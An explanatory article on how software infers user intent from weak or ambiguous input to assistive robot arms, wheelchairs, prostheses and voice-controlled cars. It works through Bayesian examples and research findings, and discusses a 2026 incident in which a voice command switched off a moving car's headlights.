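# Usability and safety when AI interprets ambiguous input to physical devices

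## Limited input and the harm a wrong guess can do

Many people with paralysis, muscle disease or an amputation depend on machines that they can direct only through a weak or narrow signal, such as a small push on a joystick, a puff of breath or a twitch in a remaining muscle. These machines include wheelchair-mounted robot arms, powered wheelchairs, exoskeletons and artificial legs. Because the signal rarely specifies what the device should do, software often estimates what the user wants from their input and its context, a step known as intent inference, and then moves the device. A good estimate lets people do things they otherwise could not, but a wrong one moves the machine against their wishes. Spoken requests to household robots and cars raise the same problem, for people with and without disabilities.

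A person in a wheelchair might use a robot arm mounted on the chair to pick up a cup from a table. The arm has seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. Placing its hand takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. (The seventh degree of freedom lets the elbow move while the hand stays still.) The user's joystick tilts along two axes, so it supplies only two of these numbers at a time. The software therefore splits the arm's movements into groups, called control modes, and the joystick drives one group until the user presses a button to move to the next.

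Gopinath, Thompson and Argall state the general case in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*. If K is the set of dimensions that the user must control, and the interface offers only d of them at once, designers have to divide K into at least |K|/d modes, rounded up. Controlling the hand, not counting the gripper, therefore takes at least three modes with this joystick and six with a one-dimensional interface.

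A person reaching for a cup might push the stick and move the hand toward it, but too high, then switch modes to lower the hand. If the hand then points the wrong way, they switch again to turn the wrist. Turning the wrist puts the fingers out of line, so they switch back. The same forward push does something different in each mode, so a user who loses track of the mode may tilt a cup they meant to lift.

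In interviews for *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2016), daily users of the JACO, a commercial arm of this kind, named mode switching as a key problem because of the time and concentration it takes. Even able-bodied users spent about 17.4% of their execution time switching modes. In *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), eleven non-disabled people in their twenties used a seven-degree-of-freedom arm and a three-axis joystick to move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. With standard mode switching, they averaged 111.9 seconds, 11.1 mode switches and 52.7 pauses.

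Wang and colleagues also tried a different mapping, in which a forward push moves the hand in the direction it is pointing and a sideways push sweeps the wrist. Times fell to 76.8 seconds and switches to 7.4. Some of the burden therefore comes from awkward mappings, and designers can remove that part without risking a wrong guess, because the new mapping does not require inferring the user's goal.

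Software can also change the mode. Herlant and colleagues found that automatic switching based on a simple model of which mode saves time significantly improved user satisfaction, and *Incrementally Learned Shared Autonomy and Intelligent Mode Switching for Assistive Teleoperation* describes using a large language model to switch modes based on the context of the task. In both cases, the software has to guess which mode the user needs, and it can guess wrong.

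### What the different channels carry

A two-axis joystick is one of the better input channels. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) distinguishes proportional interfaces, where the user chooses a signal and its strength, from discrete ones, where the user can only turn a signal on or off. In the study, 20 people, 8 of them with a spinal cord injury, did household tasks with a robot arm using three commercial interfaces: a three-axis joystick, a sip-and-puff straw (one-dimensional and proportional), and a head array, a set of switches around the head (one-dimensional and discrete). One injured participant could not use the joystick because they had no upper-limb control, and another could not use the head array because they wore a neck brace.

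The injured group found the straw somewhat harder to use than the head array. The injured and uninjured groups also differed significantly in how hard they found the joystick, so the timings above, which all came from able-bodied people, may not apply to injured users.

A sip-and-puff straw is often the only option for people with severe impairments. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) lists its four actions: hard sip, soft sip, hard puff and soft puff. Users rely on these actions both to move the robot and to change its mode. Breath pressure is hard to regulate, and fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw make it harder, so unintended commands are quite likely.

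Some devices read the body's electrical activity instead of deliberate movement. Electromyography (EMG) records signals from muscles, and electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity at the scalp. A system that turns recorded brain activity into commands is called a brain-computer interface (BCI). In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) describe such signals as noisy, low in bandwidth and highly variable, both between people and within one person. Low bandwidth means the user can convey only a few distinguishable choices in a given time. EMG also needs some working muscle. In *Assistive Technologies for Individuals with a Disability from a Neurological Condition*, Bonanno, Saracino and colleagues (2025) note that EMG-based devices don't suit people with very little residual force, and describe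 an arm exoskeleton for such users that is controlled by a very sensitive joystick or by voice.

Gaze is quick, and some people who can move little else can still control it, but people also look at many things they do not want to pick up. Speech can convey a whole request at once, though stroke and motor neurone disease can slur it or prevent it entirely. Comparable timings for all these input methods are hard to find, so any ranking by speed is rough.

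### Three sources of ambiguity

Input is ambiguous when it fits two or more intentions that call for different device actions. Noise is the most obvious source of ambiguity. Gopinath and colleagues distinguish the action the user intended at the interface, φᵢ, from the action the interface measured, φₘ. The two can differ because of motor noise, hardware wear or the person's physical limits. A distribution p(φₘ | φᵢ) describes how often the interface measures φₘ when the user intended φᵢ. For example, if a soft puff drives the arm and a hard puff changes the mode, a person who means to drive the arm but blows slightly too hard sends a valid command to change the mode instead.

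Input with too few dimensions can be ambiguous even without noise. If a cup and a glass both stand to the left, a perfect leftward push could mean either one. A better sensor would not help, because the push does not contain the information needed to tell which object the user wants.

A spoken command can be ambiguous even when the microphone picks up every word clearly. In a car at night, "turn off the lights" could refer to the cabin lamps or the headlights.

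Noise, missing dimensions and double meanings are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. Repetition or a better sensor helps against noise. When dimensions are missing, context helps, such as which objects are in reach. When a phrase has two meanings, the machine can ask the user which one is meant before it acts. Real input tends to mix these problems. For example, a slurred word may be both hard to hear and vague.

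### What the user gains and what can go wrong

Refusing to let software guess can also do harm, because without inference some users get a slow and tiring device and others get none. Gopinath and colleagues note that continuous control through a sip-and-puff quickly leads to fatigue. The CPS-VO project description *Learning control sharing strategies for assistive cyber-physical systems* calls mode switching cumbersome with two- and three-axis joysticks and prohibitive with one-dimensional interfaces, and suggests that easing it could open robot arms to people who currently cannot use them.

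The usual compromise is shared control (also known as shared autonomy), in which the user's input and the machine's own commands jointly move the device. Arbitration is the rule that sets how much weight each gets. Users may want the machine's share to be small. Nejati Javaremi and Argall cite an earlier study in which wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries preferred to keep as much control as possible.

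When software shares control of a device, its mistakes have physical effects. A false activation occurs when the device acts without an intended command, and a missed command occurs when it fails to act on one. Designers can often reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. For example, raising the breath pressure that counts as a puff keeps stray breaths from moving a robotic arm, but some deliberate puffs then go undetected. A missed command isn't always the safer failure, because missing a "stop" command leaves the machine moving.

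The software may also correctly detect that the user wants something but pick the wrong goal. A gripper could then close on a hand instead of a handle, or hot tea could spill into someone's lap. Bonanno and colleagues report that patients and physiotherapists worry that a rigid exoskeleton may interpret a walking person as trying to sit down, and force the movement. The worry is understandable, but it doesn't show how often such accidents happen.

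### Why accuracy does not measure safety

If an artificial leg interprets the wearer's intention correctly on 99 steps out of 100, it still misreads ten steps in a thousand, and the accuracy rate doesn't show whether those ten errors were trivial or made the wearer fall.

The best evidence comes from powered above-knee prostheses, which have a motor at the knee. *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses* (Zhang, Liu and Huang, 2015) explains the usual design. An upper layer of software recognises the task, or locomotion mode, such as level walking, a slope or stairs. A lower layer makes the knee behave like a spring and damper, with a stiffness, a damping coefficient and a resting angle for each mode and each phase of the step. When the upper layer picks the wrong mode, the lower layer applies the wrong values. The effect depends on how much those values change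 what the knee does at that moment. The paper measures it by comparing the knee's mechanical work, the integral of torque times angular velocity over time (W = ∫ τω dt), with and without the error.

*Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* (NC State, 2014) describes an older study by the same three researchers, in which five able-bodied people and two above-knee amputees walked in a laboratory on a powered leg programmed to make mistakes. The team applied four types of recognition error, varied how long each lasted and when in the step it occurred, and recorded how stable people felt and how their bodies moved. Some errors went unnoticed, especially those that were brief or came while the leg bore no weight. Errors that lasted longer, or that came while the person was standing on the prosthesis, were more noticeable. The most disruptive ones also involved a large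 change in mechanical work. Zhang and colleagues proposed counting these "critical errors" as a separate index for judging recognition software.

The result is twelve years old and comes from only seven people. Later work has mostly refined it. In the 2015 study, again with five able-bodied people and two amputees, Zhang and colleagues switched the leg's mode at ten different moments as the wearer moved between level ground and a ramp. Everyone wore a safety harness and completed every transition, but only a switch within a window of about three or four gait phases left everyone's balance undisturbed. For the able-bodied participants, the window ran from the end of one stance phase, through the swing, to the start of the next. Switching to the correct mode too early or too late could therefore unbalance someone, and an accuracy score that ignores timing would not reflect this. The wearers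 also felt unstable in some trials where their whole-body motion stayed within the normal range.

Naseri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Association of Quantitative Gait Stability Metrics With User Perception*, complicate the idea of a fixed list of critical errors. Seven above-knee amputees walked on level ground while the researchers injected 200-millisecond control faults during stance. The researchers had matched the fault strengths beforehand to what each person perceived as a small, medium or large disturbance. Each person experienced roughly 160 faults, divided equally among the strengths by design, yet the number they rated "large" ranged from 12 to 43. People also sometimes rated the same fault differently at different times. This may be partly because they reacted fast and kept changing how they recovered. So the harm depends on the person's response as well as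 on the state of the device. All three studies come from overlapping teams, though, so an independent replication with more amputees would be useful.

The review *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses* found reported accuracies between 75% and 99% and concluded that their effect on how amputees walk is unclear. The most common confusion it found is between ramps and level ground. Another review, *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, notes that the leg often still behaves tolerably after this mistake because the two gaits are similar. *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration* points out that some commercial legs have no ramp mode. Confusing level walking with going down stairs is much harder on the wearer. *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction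 of Locomotor Activities* identifies the top of a staircase as the place where a misread transition is especially likely to cause injury. A recogniser that often confuses ramps with level ground could therefore be safer than a more accurate one that occasionally fails at the stairs.

The harm from a wrong guess also depends on how the device is built. *Locomotion Mode Recognition with Inertial Signals for Hip Joint Exoskeleton* argues that its exoskeleton is less likely to cause a fall when it picks the wrong mode, because some of its joints move passively and its structure flexes slightly. Over long use, mismatched assistance could still tire the wearer and raise the risk of falling.

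Better probabilities alone would not close the gap. A system's confidence is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is correct nine times in ten when it reports 90%. That 90% may be plenty while the foot is in the air but far too little at the top of the stairs. Similarly, a robot arm might need less confidence to move an empty gripper in open space than to move a full spoon near someone's mouth.

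When *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* appeared, manufacturers favoured manual mode switching in many commercial artificial legs. The review suggests this was presumably because an unambiguous switch is safer than a seamless one. The wearer changes modes by pressing a key fob or making an extra body movement, which Zhang and colleagues call cumbersome and sometimes unreliable.

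## Working out the user's goal from a weak signal

Software that guesses the user's goal usually starts with a list of candidate goals, such as the objects within a robotic arm's reach. It keeps a probability for each goal and uses Bayes' rule to update it after every new input. For each goal, the software multiplies the prior, which is the goal's probability before the input, by the likelihood, which is the chance that a person with that goal would have produced that input. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one. Each result, called the posterior, becomes the prior for the next input.

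Take an invented example. A cup and a box of tissues stand to the left of a robot arm. The software gives each a prior of 0.45 and reserves 0.10 for the possibility that the user intends nothing and has only bumped the stick. Then the stick moves briefly to the left, a single pulse. Suppose a person who wants the cup would produce that pulse with probability 0.6, one who wants a tissue with probability 0.4, and one who wants nothing with probability 0.1. The products are 0.27, 0.18 and 0.01, which sum to 0.46, so the cup's posterior is 0.27/0.46, or about 0.59. More pulses of the same kind raise it slowly:

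| Pulses so far | Cup | Tissues | Nothing intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | under 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 | under 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | under 0.01 |

Each pulse multiplies the odds that the user wants the cup rather than the tissues by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so it takes eight pulses to pass 95%. Those extra pulses take time and, for someone who drives the arm by breath, effort. A designer who wants the arm to start helping after one pulse has to accept that guessing the cup will be wrong about four times in ten.

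The later rows also assume that the pulses are independent, meaning that for a given goal, an error in one pulse doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. If a single spasm pushes the stick left three times, the software counts one event as three pieces of evidence and still calculates 0.77.

### Shaky hands and changed minds

The likelihoods in the example came from nowhere. A real system needs a model of how people steer, and the model has to allow for people who steer badly. Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, borrow one from cognitive science, in which the user is "Boltzmann-rational": better commands are more likely, but worse ones still happen. In symbols,

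P(u | s, g) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, u, g)),

where u is the user's command, s is the arm's current position, g is a goal and Q scores how good the command is for reaching that goal. They compute the score from how closely the user's command agrees in direction with the command the machine itself would issue to get there.

The rationality index, β, sets how strongly each command affects the software's estimate of the user's goal. At β = 0, every command is equally likely whatever the goal, so steering carries no information. Suppose a push straight at the cup scores 1 for the cup and 0 for the tissues. A β of 0.4 then gives odds of about 1.5 to 1 for the cup, much as in the example above. A β of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1, and a single pulse would put the cup's probability at roughly 0.95. The higher setting is dangerous for a person with a tremor, because one stray twitch produces near-certainty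 about the wrong object, but too low a setting delays the help.

Jain and Argall fitted a single β for all users from a pilot experiment and left individual tuning to future work. Their twelve participants were able-bodied novices aged 19 to 35 using a three-axis joystick, so the fitted value is weak evidence of the right β for a sip-and-puff user.

Designers can measure a person's input errors directly. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* measured them in ten people using a sip-and-puff straw. The researchers first tested how often each person chose the wrong breath action for a given movement, then how often the straw registered a different action from the one the person was asked to perform. They included both error rates in that person's model.

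Suppose someone in the middle of a long reach registers a hard puff, which changes the mode. The software estimates a 0.9 chance that they want to keep moving and a 0.1 chance that they want a new mode. If 20% of this person's attempted soft puffs and 90% of their attempted hard puffs come out hard, the products are 0.18 and 0.09, so the odds are two to one that they meant to puff softly. The software in the study blocked or corrected a command only when its uncertainty fell below a set limit. Two-to-one odds may well not meet that limit, in which case the hard puff would change the mode. Blocking and correcting both reduced completion time, mode switches and frustration, though the study used a point on a screen in place of a robot. In separate simulations, the benefit shrank as the simulated users' understanding of which breath did what got worse.

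People also change their minds. A system that only multiplies evidence can become so sure of the cup that a user who now wants a tissue has to cancel all the earlier pulses one by one. Jain and Argall therefore shift some probability between the goals before each update:

b_t(g) ∝ P(θ_t | g) · Σ_g′ P(g | g′) · b_{t−1}(g′),

where b_t(g) is the probability of goal g at time t, θ_t is the new observation, and P(g | g′) is the chance that the user has moved from goal g′ to goal g since the last step. They set the total chance of a change at 10% per step. In the cup example, that setting lowers the three-pulse figure from 0.77 to 0.74. It also imposes a ceiling: with pulses this weak the cup never gets past about 0.89, however many the user sends.

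Jain and Argall measure confidence as the difference in probability between the two most likely goals, and their robot gives no help until that difference exceeds 0.30. In the original example, the difference is 0.20 after one pulse and 0.38 after two, so the arm would wait for the second pulse.

Tests on a six-degree-of-freedom arm compared the new Bayesian method with two older ones. A rule that favours the nearest object was rarely confidently wrong, but mostly because it stayed unsure until the hand had almost arrived. An earlier Bayesian method, based on the path so far, identified the goal soonest but was often confidently wrong when people switched goals halfway. On those trials, the new method did significantly better on log-loss, a score that heavily penalises confident errors. The two Bayesian methods did not differ significantly in the percentage of time they were correct.

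People finished faster and changed modes less often with assistance switched on. Some of that improvement may come from practice, since participants did every task unaided first. Jain and Argall also had people watch recorded arm movements and name the target. The full version of their algorithm was right more often than these observers, who tended to say "not sure" rather than give a wrong answer. For an assistive arm, withholding a guess may be better than risking a wrong one.

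### When the goal is not on the list

Now suppose the person wants a phone that is beyond the cup but not on the list. They push left three times. The software multiplies the same numbers as before and again gives the cup 0.77.

The error comes from dividing by the sum, which forces the listed possibilities to share all of the probability. Likelihoods of 0.006, 0.004 and 0.001 mean that the input fits none of them well, yet they produce exactly the same posteriors as 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The "nothing intended" entry doesn't correct this, because people at rest seldom push the stick, and three deliberate pushes towards the phone therefore lower that entry's probability from 0.10 to below 0.001. If the phone had been on the list, with a prior of 0.30 like the other two objects and a likelihood of 0.9 per push, its probability would have reached 0.72 and the cup's would have dropped to 0.21.

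Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, proposed a way to detect the omission, which was to check how well each goal explains the input on its own terms. For each known goal, the software works out the excess cost of the user's path. This is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cheapest route from the start. Cost might be the summed distance to the goal. The fit is then roughly

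β = (t · k) / (2 × excess cost),

where t is the number of time steps and k the number of dimensions in the command. (The version they used adds a constant to the excess cost.) After ten steps with a three-dimensional command, an excess of 3 gives a β of 5, and an excess of 30 gives 0.5. While the most likely goal has a β of 1 or less, the user keeps full control.

In a test of the idea, a simulated arm moved along the best path to an unlisted goal. The ordinary posterior for one of the listed goals climbed quickly to 1, so a rule based on it would have taken all control from the user. The separate β values stayed low for every listed goal, and the new rule left the user in control.

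Eleven people, ten of them men and most with a technical background, then used a keyboard to steer the simulated seven-degree-of-freedom arm (the pandemic ruled out a real one). They reached for a listed goal, reached for an unlisted one, and poured from a cup at an unlisted place. On the listed goal, the new method did about as well as an older one that takes more control as the hand nears the most likely goal. On the two unlisted tasks, it needed significantly fewer key presses than the older method and kept closer to the intended path. Its results there were practically indistinguishable from those with no assistance, which is about the most a detector can achieve alone, because recognising that the goal is unknown doesn't reveal what it is.

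Participants had to demonstrate a new task five times before the software helped with it. The software then made pouring less work and the movement more efficient. Reaching also took less effort but got no more accurate. In the pouring trials, the older method scored well on efficiency, apparently because it guided people smoothly to the wrong place, which suggests that efficiency scores alone can be misleading.

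This approach makes β ambiguous. For Jain and Argall, a low value means that the person steers imprecisely, while for Zurek and colleagues it means that the list of goals is incomplete. A shaky reach for the cup and a steady reach for the phone can therefore produce the same value. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy user with a known goal might appear to be doing something new. The software would then withdraw its help from the people who need it most. Giving five unaided demonstrations would also be demanding for someone who steers with a straw.

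Another remedy is to rebuild the list of candidate goals continually from camera images. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this, called VOSA, for vision-only shared autonomy. A depth camera on the robot's wrist produces a point cloud, and the software removes the table and the background. An off-the-shelf object detector counts the objects, a clustering algorithm splits the remaining points into that many clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a candidate goal. The software needs no advance list or demonstrations. It then scores each candidate by adding 0.3 times the agreement between the user's command and the direction of the object to 0.7 times a term that grows as the robot's hand gets closer. This score isn't a probability, and it heavily favours nearby objects.

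Eighteen people from a university campus, with an average age of 25, used a game controller to operate a real seven-degree-of-freedom robot arm. They did three tasks unaided, with VOSA, and with the same assistance working from a prepared list.

In the first task, moving two objects onto pedestals, the prepared list was perfect. VOSA was significantly faster than unaided control, and its average time was within 10.5% (about eight seconds) of the version with the perfect list.

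In the second, the target stood behind two other objects and the researchers had left it off the prepared list. The list-based assistance kept pulling the hand towards the two listed objects, and one participant concluded that the robot was stuck in an infinite loop. VOSA and unaided control were both significantly quicker than the list-based assistance and took less effort. People rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7 with the faulty list, 2.1 with VOSA and 1.6 with no help. Nobody preferred the faulty list. Participants could overpower it only because Belsare and colleagues had capped the machine's share of control at 80%.

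In the third task, someone unloaded drinks onto the table while the participant shelved them, so the prepared list went out of date. With VOSA, participants took 1.7% less time and used 7.7% less joystick input than with the outdated list, but neither difference was significant.

In the second task, the missing goal made assistance worse than none. This result can't be used to estimate how often goals would be missing in a home, because the researchers removed this one on purpose. VOSA also has a closed list. The experiment supplied the places where objects could go, and the method assumes that the detector counts correctly, although Belsare and colleagues report that poor lighting can disrupt detection. No clump of points represents the goal of someone who wants to nudge a curtain aside or move the arm out of their face.

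For a mobile robot, designers can list every reachable position as a possible goal. Muraoka, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation*, use a neural network to score each position on a map against the user's latest command, then multiply the scores over a fixed number of past commands. Many positions get nearly the same score because a few "go left" commands fit half the positions in the room. The software picks whichever of the top-scoring positions is nearest the robot, so it commits to a short stretch at a time. This works because a floor plan is finite and the robot has mapped it beforehand. An arm that has to grasp, tilt and pour has far more possible goals.

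### Asking for input that separates the goals

Additional pulses increase confidence slowly if each is nearly as likely under one goal as under the other. Suppose the cup stands on the table and the tissues on a shelf above it, both to the left. Leftward pushes hardly distinguish them. If a downward push has a likelihood of 0.9 for the cup and 0.1 for the tissues, a single one would raise the probability that the user wants the cup from 0.45 to 0.88.

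*Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) describes a system that selects the control mode in which the user's movements should reveal the most about their goal. For each way the robot arm can move, the software simulates a short movement in both directions and recalculates the probability of every goal. It then scores how far apart the probabilities are, based on the highest probability, its lead over the second, the differences between all pairs, and how quickly the probabilities would diverge if the movement continued. It adds up the scores for the movements in each mode and selects the mode with the highest total. The user presses a button to request the switch and can still change modes manually.

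Eight people tried the method on a real robotic arm, using a two-axis joystick and a head array, which needed seven modes. The method significantly reduced button presses with the head array. It also reduced manual mode switches with the joystick, but the extra presses to request help cancelled out that reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly for either device. So the method seems to help where input is most limited, which is also where people need it.

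However, people succeeded less often with the new system, completing 148 of 160 trials (92.5%) against 94 of 96 (98%) with manual switching. There were only fourteen failures, thirteen of them in the harder pouring task, so the difference could be chance, but it deserves a larger test. The threshold for help may have contributed. With five objects on the table, the robot began to assist once the leading goal's estimated probability reached 0.24 and gave full assistance above 0.28. At 0.28, even a perfectly calibrated system would be wrong nearly three times out of four. Jain and Argall's rule is far stricter, but neither pair of researchers derived their thresholds from the consequences of a wrong movement.

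Some people also switched out of the mode they had asked for without issuing a movement command, so the software got no information from it. The most informative mode may not be the one a person wants to move in next.

### When the user intends nothing

Software can usually detect when a user has given an input with a joystick. A brain-computer interface records brain activity all the time, whether or not the user wants anything to move, so the software must continually determine whether that activity contains a command.

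Even a low error rate can produce many unwanted movements when software makes decisions frequently. If the software makes one decision a second and wrongly detects a command in 1% of idle seconds, a person who sits still for an hour gets 3,600 × 0.01 = 36 false activations. If the same person gives twenty one-second commands an hour and the software detects 80% of them, the device makes 16 wanted movements and about 36 unwanted ones, so more than two thirds of its movements are unwanted.

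A stricter threshold for each decision reduces false activations, and so does combining evidence from several decisions. Suppose the device moves only after three positive decisions in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of three false ones is 0.01³, or one in a million, and false activations fall from 36 an hour to about one in 280 hours. But the rule also delays real commands. Even if the person sustains the command and the software has an 80% chance of detecting it at each decision, the chance of three detections in a row is only 51%. The device can't respond before the third second, and the average wait rises from about 1.25 seconds to 4.8, which is too long for a stop command.

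The gain also depends on errors being independent, which they seldom are in real signals. The detector might still be wrong in 1% of idle seconds overall, but have a 50% chance of another false positive in the second after each one, because whatever caused the first is still there. The 36 false positives an hour would then arrive in about 18 runs. A quarter of the runs would last three seconds or more, causing four or five false activations an hour. The three-in-a-row rule would still help, but it would let through more than a thousand times as many errors as it would if they were independent.

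Errors are likely to come in runs, for several reasons. Software often smooths its input, as Jain and Argall do with a two-second moving average, so neighbouring decisions share much of the same data. A spasm or a shifted electrode affects more than one reading. Someone who misremembers which breath gives which command will keep making the same mistake. Brain signals also drift. In *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving*, Vanacker, Millán and colleagues (2007) describe EEG as inherently non-stationary, meaning its statistical properties change over time, and they had to keep retraining their classifier as people drove.

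Muraoka and colleagues had ten people drive a real robot through a mock kitchen and living room using simulated brain input, at one command a second. They degraded the input by replacing up to 30% of the commands at random. Their method reduced collisions in every experiment and shortened the routes most clearly when the input was coarse and noisy. But random replacement produces independent errors, which are the easiest to average out using a history of commands. A real decoder that misreads "left" as "right" for ten seconds would be a much harder test.

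Vanacker and colleagues used real EEG, but tested only two able-bodied people with a simulated wheelchair. The classifier gave probabilities for forward, left and right twice a second. Its top choice matched one person's intended direction 57% of the time on the first day and 64% on the fifth. For the other, accuracy rose from 47% to 63% by the third day and then declined. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the signal was informative but poor.

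To improve on it, they multiplied the classifier's probabilities by a second set based on a laser scan of the surroundings. Suppose the chair approaches a junction with a wall on the right, and the classifier gives right 0.5, left 0.3 and forward 0.2. The scan gives 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The products are 0, 0.15 and 0.10, so the chair turns left. This filter clearly helped on days when the brain signal was bad, but it made performance worse on some of the best days. It assumes that the user always wants to travel smoothly forward through open space. A user who wants to pull up beside that wall can't choose to turn right, because the scan sets the probability of right to zero, however high the classifier's probability is.

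The classifier had no option for "no command". It always divided its probability among three directions, and a user who needed a rest had to call out "stop" to pause the system. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well it told directions apart when the user wanted to move. A person choosing such a chair would also need to know how often it sets off while they are reading, talking or dozing. The consequences of a false command depend partly on how long it lasts. One forward command added 0.5 metres per second and could hold for up to ten seconds, so a single false one might carry a stationary chair five metres unless obstacle avoidance intervened.

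Designers also have to decide how the system should interpret a pause in input once a movement has begun. People stop giving input because they are tired or changing modes, because they are happy with what the arm is doing, or because something is wrong. In Gopinath and Argall's system, the probabilities drift back towards equality during a pause, and after a long enough pause no goal is probable enough to trigger assistance. In a simulation with random dropouts, this method identified the goal as accurately as the usual Bayesian update while input was arriving (about 87% of the time for both).

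When the user lets go of the stick, VOSA treats the pause as permission for the robot to take over and continue towards the object with the highest score. Closeness makes up most of the score, so the robot's own approach raises that object's score. This suits a tired user when the gripper is already in front of the right object, but the robot responds the same way when a user has just dropped the controller.

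## Turning spoken and typed requests into device commands

A spoken request such as "bring me that cup" names an action and a kind of object, which pushing a joystick cannot do. Before the device can act, software has to turn the sound into text, work out what the text means, match that meaning to an object in the room, and call the device function that carries out the request. A typed request skips only the first step.

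Each conversion can go wrong, as in this invented example:

| Step | Intended result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound to text | "Bring me that cup" | "Bring me that cap" |
| Text to meaning | Hand a cup to the user | Put a cup down near the user |
| Meaning to object | The empty cup by the sink | The cup of hot tea behind it |
| Object to device function | Carry the cup upright | Carry it tilted, as if it were a book |

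If each of the four steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Later steps may not catch an earlier mistake, because the wrong request can still make sense, as "bring me that cap" does if there is a cap in the room.

### What a request can leave out

Even a perfectly transcribed request can leave out information the device needs. The most familiar problem is an unclear reference, such as "that one". In *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) have the software list every object in view that has all the properties the user mentioned. They define the reference as clear if the list contains exactly one object. If the user asks for the red block and the list contains two, or none, the robot doesn't have enough information to act.

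"Turn off all the lights" doesn't specify which lights "all" includes. Mistakes about scope are particularly risky because they can affect functions the user wasn't thinking about.

Other requests lack a quantity. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) includes the sample instruction "Adjust the position slightly and proceed". A slight movement might be a millimetre for a surgical instrument and twenty centimetres for a wheelchair. A camera can help identify which object a speaker means by "that one", but it can't show how far they mean by "slightly".

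A request may also depend on context that the words leave out. "Help me with the laundry" could mean fetching the detergent, emptying the dryer or picking up a sock, depending on what the person has already done and which parts they find difficult.

### A car's headlights and a sunroof

On the night of 25 February 2026, a voice command turned off the headlights of a moving Lynk & Co Z20, a compact electric SUV sold in China. The driver says he was on a highway and asked the car to turn off its cabin reading lights, but the headlights went out as well. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reports that when he tried to turn them back on by voice, the system replied that the "operation could not be completed". He says he then couldn't see the median. The car crashed, and a dashcam recorded it. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling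 Headlights With a Voice Command*, notes that the people in the car seem to be talking normally just afterwards, though their condition is unclear.

Mu Jun, a sales executive at Lynk & Co, apologised the next day on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026) reports that he confirmed that a voice command had mistakenly turned off the headlights of a moving Z20. He also said the company had already changed the software with an over-the-air update. Drivers can now turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving.

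The driver is the source for the exact request, the failed attempts to restore the lights and the claim that darkness caused the crash. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) gives the request as "turn off the reading light", while Huang's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“师傅停止下雨”登上热搜背后* (2026), gives it as "turn off all reading lights". News reports also differ on whether the car hit a guardrail, the median or a barrier on the right side of the road.

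If either version of the wording is accurate, the request wasn't ambiguous, because headlights are not reading lights. The software could have made the mistake at several points. The speech recogniser might have dropped the word "reading". The language software might have widened "all reading lights" to "all lights", as InsideEVs suggests. Or it might have interpreted the request correctly but called a function that switched off more than the reading lights. None of these reports includes a technical explanation from the company, so the cause remains uncertain.

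Owners of other cars soon tested their own. The website CnEVPost reported that some Zeekr and Deepal cars were also affected, according to InsideEVs and Ismail. The cars generally refused explicit commands to turn off the headlights, but on some models a general command such as "turn off all lights" worked. This suggests that the safeguard blocked explicit requests about headlights rather than every command that would turn them off.

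A safeguard of that kind might also explain why the Z20's driver couldn't turn his headlights back on. If the software blocked any voice command that mentioned the headlights, it would also have blocked "turn on the headlights". This is speculation, since the owners tested only switching lights off and no report explains why the driver's command failed. But the possibility is a reason for designers to check the command that undoes an action as carefully as the action itself.

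Zeekr acknowledged that a few vague commands, including "turn off all lights", could mistakenly switch off the exterior lights on some models. Huang reports that the company updated how its software interprets these commands and began checking safety-related functions across its whole range. Zeekr's fix, as described, depends on the software recognising every vague phrase that might switch off the headlights. Lynk & Co's fix instead removes a function from voice control while the car is moving, regardless of how the software interprets the command.

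Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told Global Times that the incident was better seen as a stage in the development of smart cars than as a failure of product quality. Some Lynk & Co owners disagreed, calling it a core safety flaw that should never have occurred. The owners have the better argument, because Lynk & Co had its new restriction ready within about a day and could presumably have added it before the crash.

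A few months later, a passenger in a ride-hailing car on the Chinese island of Hainan filmed the opposite failure. Huang reports that heavy rain poured through the open sunroof while the driver repeatedly shouted "close the sunroof" and nothing happened. Everyone got soaked before he closed it by hand. According to the passenger, the driver said the sunroof had opened by itself. If so, the missed command followed a false activation.

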